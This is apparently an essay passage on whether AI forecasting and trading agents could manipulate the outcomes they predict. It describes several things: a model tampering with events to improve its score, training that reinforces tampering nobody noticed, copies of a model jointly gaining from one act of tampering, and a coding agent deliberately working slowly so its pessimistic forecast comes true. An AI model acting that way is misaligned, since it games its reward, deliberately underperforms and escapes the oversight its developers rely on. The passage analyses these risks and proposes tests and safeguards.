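The four factors that determine whether manipulation is profitable for a gambler all differ for a model. The model's stake on each question is usually small, since the quadratic loss can't exceed 1. This limits the gain from any one act of manipulation, as baseball's $200 cap on single-pitch bets does, although a model may answer thousands of questions. A trading agent has no such limit unless its owner sets one.

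An AI predictor's power over events depends mainly on what its operators connect it to. A model that can only read the web and give a probability has little influence if nobody acts on its answer. One that can place orders, send emails or change a company's software may have more power over some events than any single employee.

Ordinary punishments have little effect on a model, which can't go to prison or lose a $20 million contract, although the people who run it can. The nearest equivalent is a penalty in training when developers catch it tampering. If tampering improves the score by 0.4 and developers catch it 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 8 to outweigh the gain, and the largest possible loss on a question is only 1. Even then, training would reinforce the attempts that nobody noticed.

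Developers can record every search, message and order a model makes, whereas investigators had to obtain Emmanuel Clase's phone messages after the event. A model may also lose reward by tampering with an outcome if other parts of its training favor following rules, just as an employee may lose a bonus by delaying a project.

AI predictors are harder to compare to a betting ring when they are copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that a market of 1,000 agents running the same model contains about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. In a zero-sum contest this similarity partly helps, because predictors that agree have little to gain or lose from the outcome. But they may also share errors, which none of them would then correct.

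If developers score copies of an AI predictor separately, one act of tampering could improve every copy's score. A human fixer has to pay accomplices, whose bets also worsen the odds, but one copy's score doesn't fall when other copies benefit from the same tampering. If the copies acted as a group, which nothing in the scoring rule makes them do, tampering by one could therefore be worth far more to the group than to any member.

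### What forecasting and trading models have done so far

Language models already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in a market of 12 memecoins, coins that people buy mostly as jokes or speculation. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. A second group, which traded mostly with pretend money at live prices, lost money overall. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports better results in live stock and cryptocurrency markets, where some agents made a profit.

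A large enough order moves the price of a small coin, so trading agents can influence what they bet on, but that doesn't mean they have done so deliberately. Xu, Tang and colleagues warned in their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that forecasts can influence outcomes in markets, but found that existing evaluations had not established this effect.

Many of these evaluations couldn't have detected an AI agent manipulating an outcome. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tests agents by replaying old Kalshi trades, so the events are over before the agent places its first order. Live tests are better, but to detect manipulation, researchers would also have to know what would have happened without the agent. The lack of known cases is reassuring about models that only read and forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about future agents with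 more money and access.

Researchers could test whether scoring forecasts leads agents to manipulate outcomes by letting similar agents influence a harmless event, such as when a simulated delivery arrives, and scoring only some of them on their forecasts. If the scored agents changed the delivery time more often, the scoring would be the likely cause. The researchers could then repeat the test with zero-sum scoring, or with penalties for tampering.

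Developers can also limit a forecaster's control over the events it predicts, which exchanges often cannot do. Unlike a pitcher or an engineer, a model that forecasts from news and public data doesn't get its knowledge from controlling the event. Han and colleagues' models improved with only web search, so keeping a forecasting model away from trading accounts and company software may reduce its accuracy only slightly.

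A model that forecasts its own work can't be separated from the outcome it predicts. A coding agent that has to say whether it will finish by Friday is in the same position as the IBM workers who predicted their own completion times. If it is rewarded only for an accurate forecast, it can predict that it won't finish and then work slowly to make the forecast correct.
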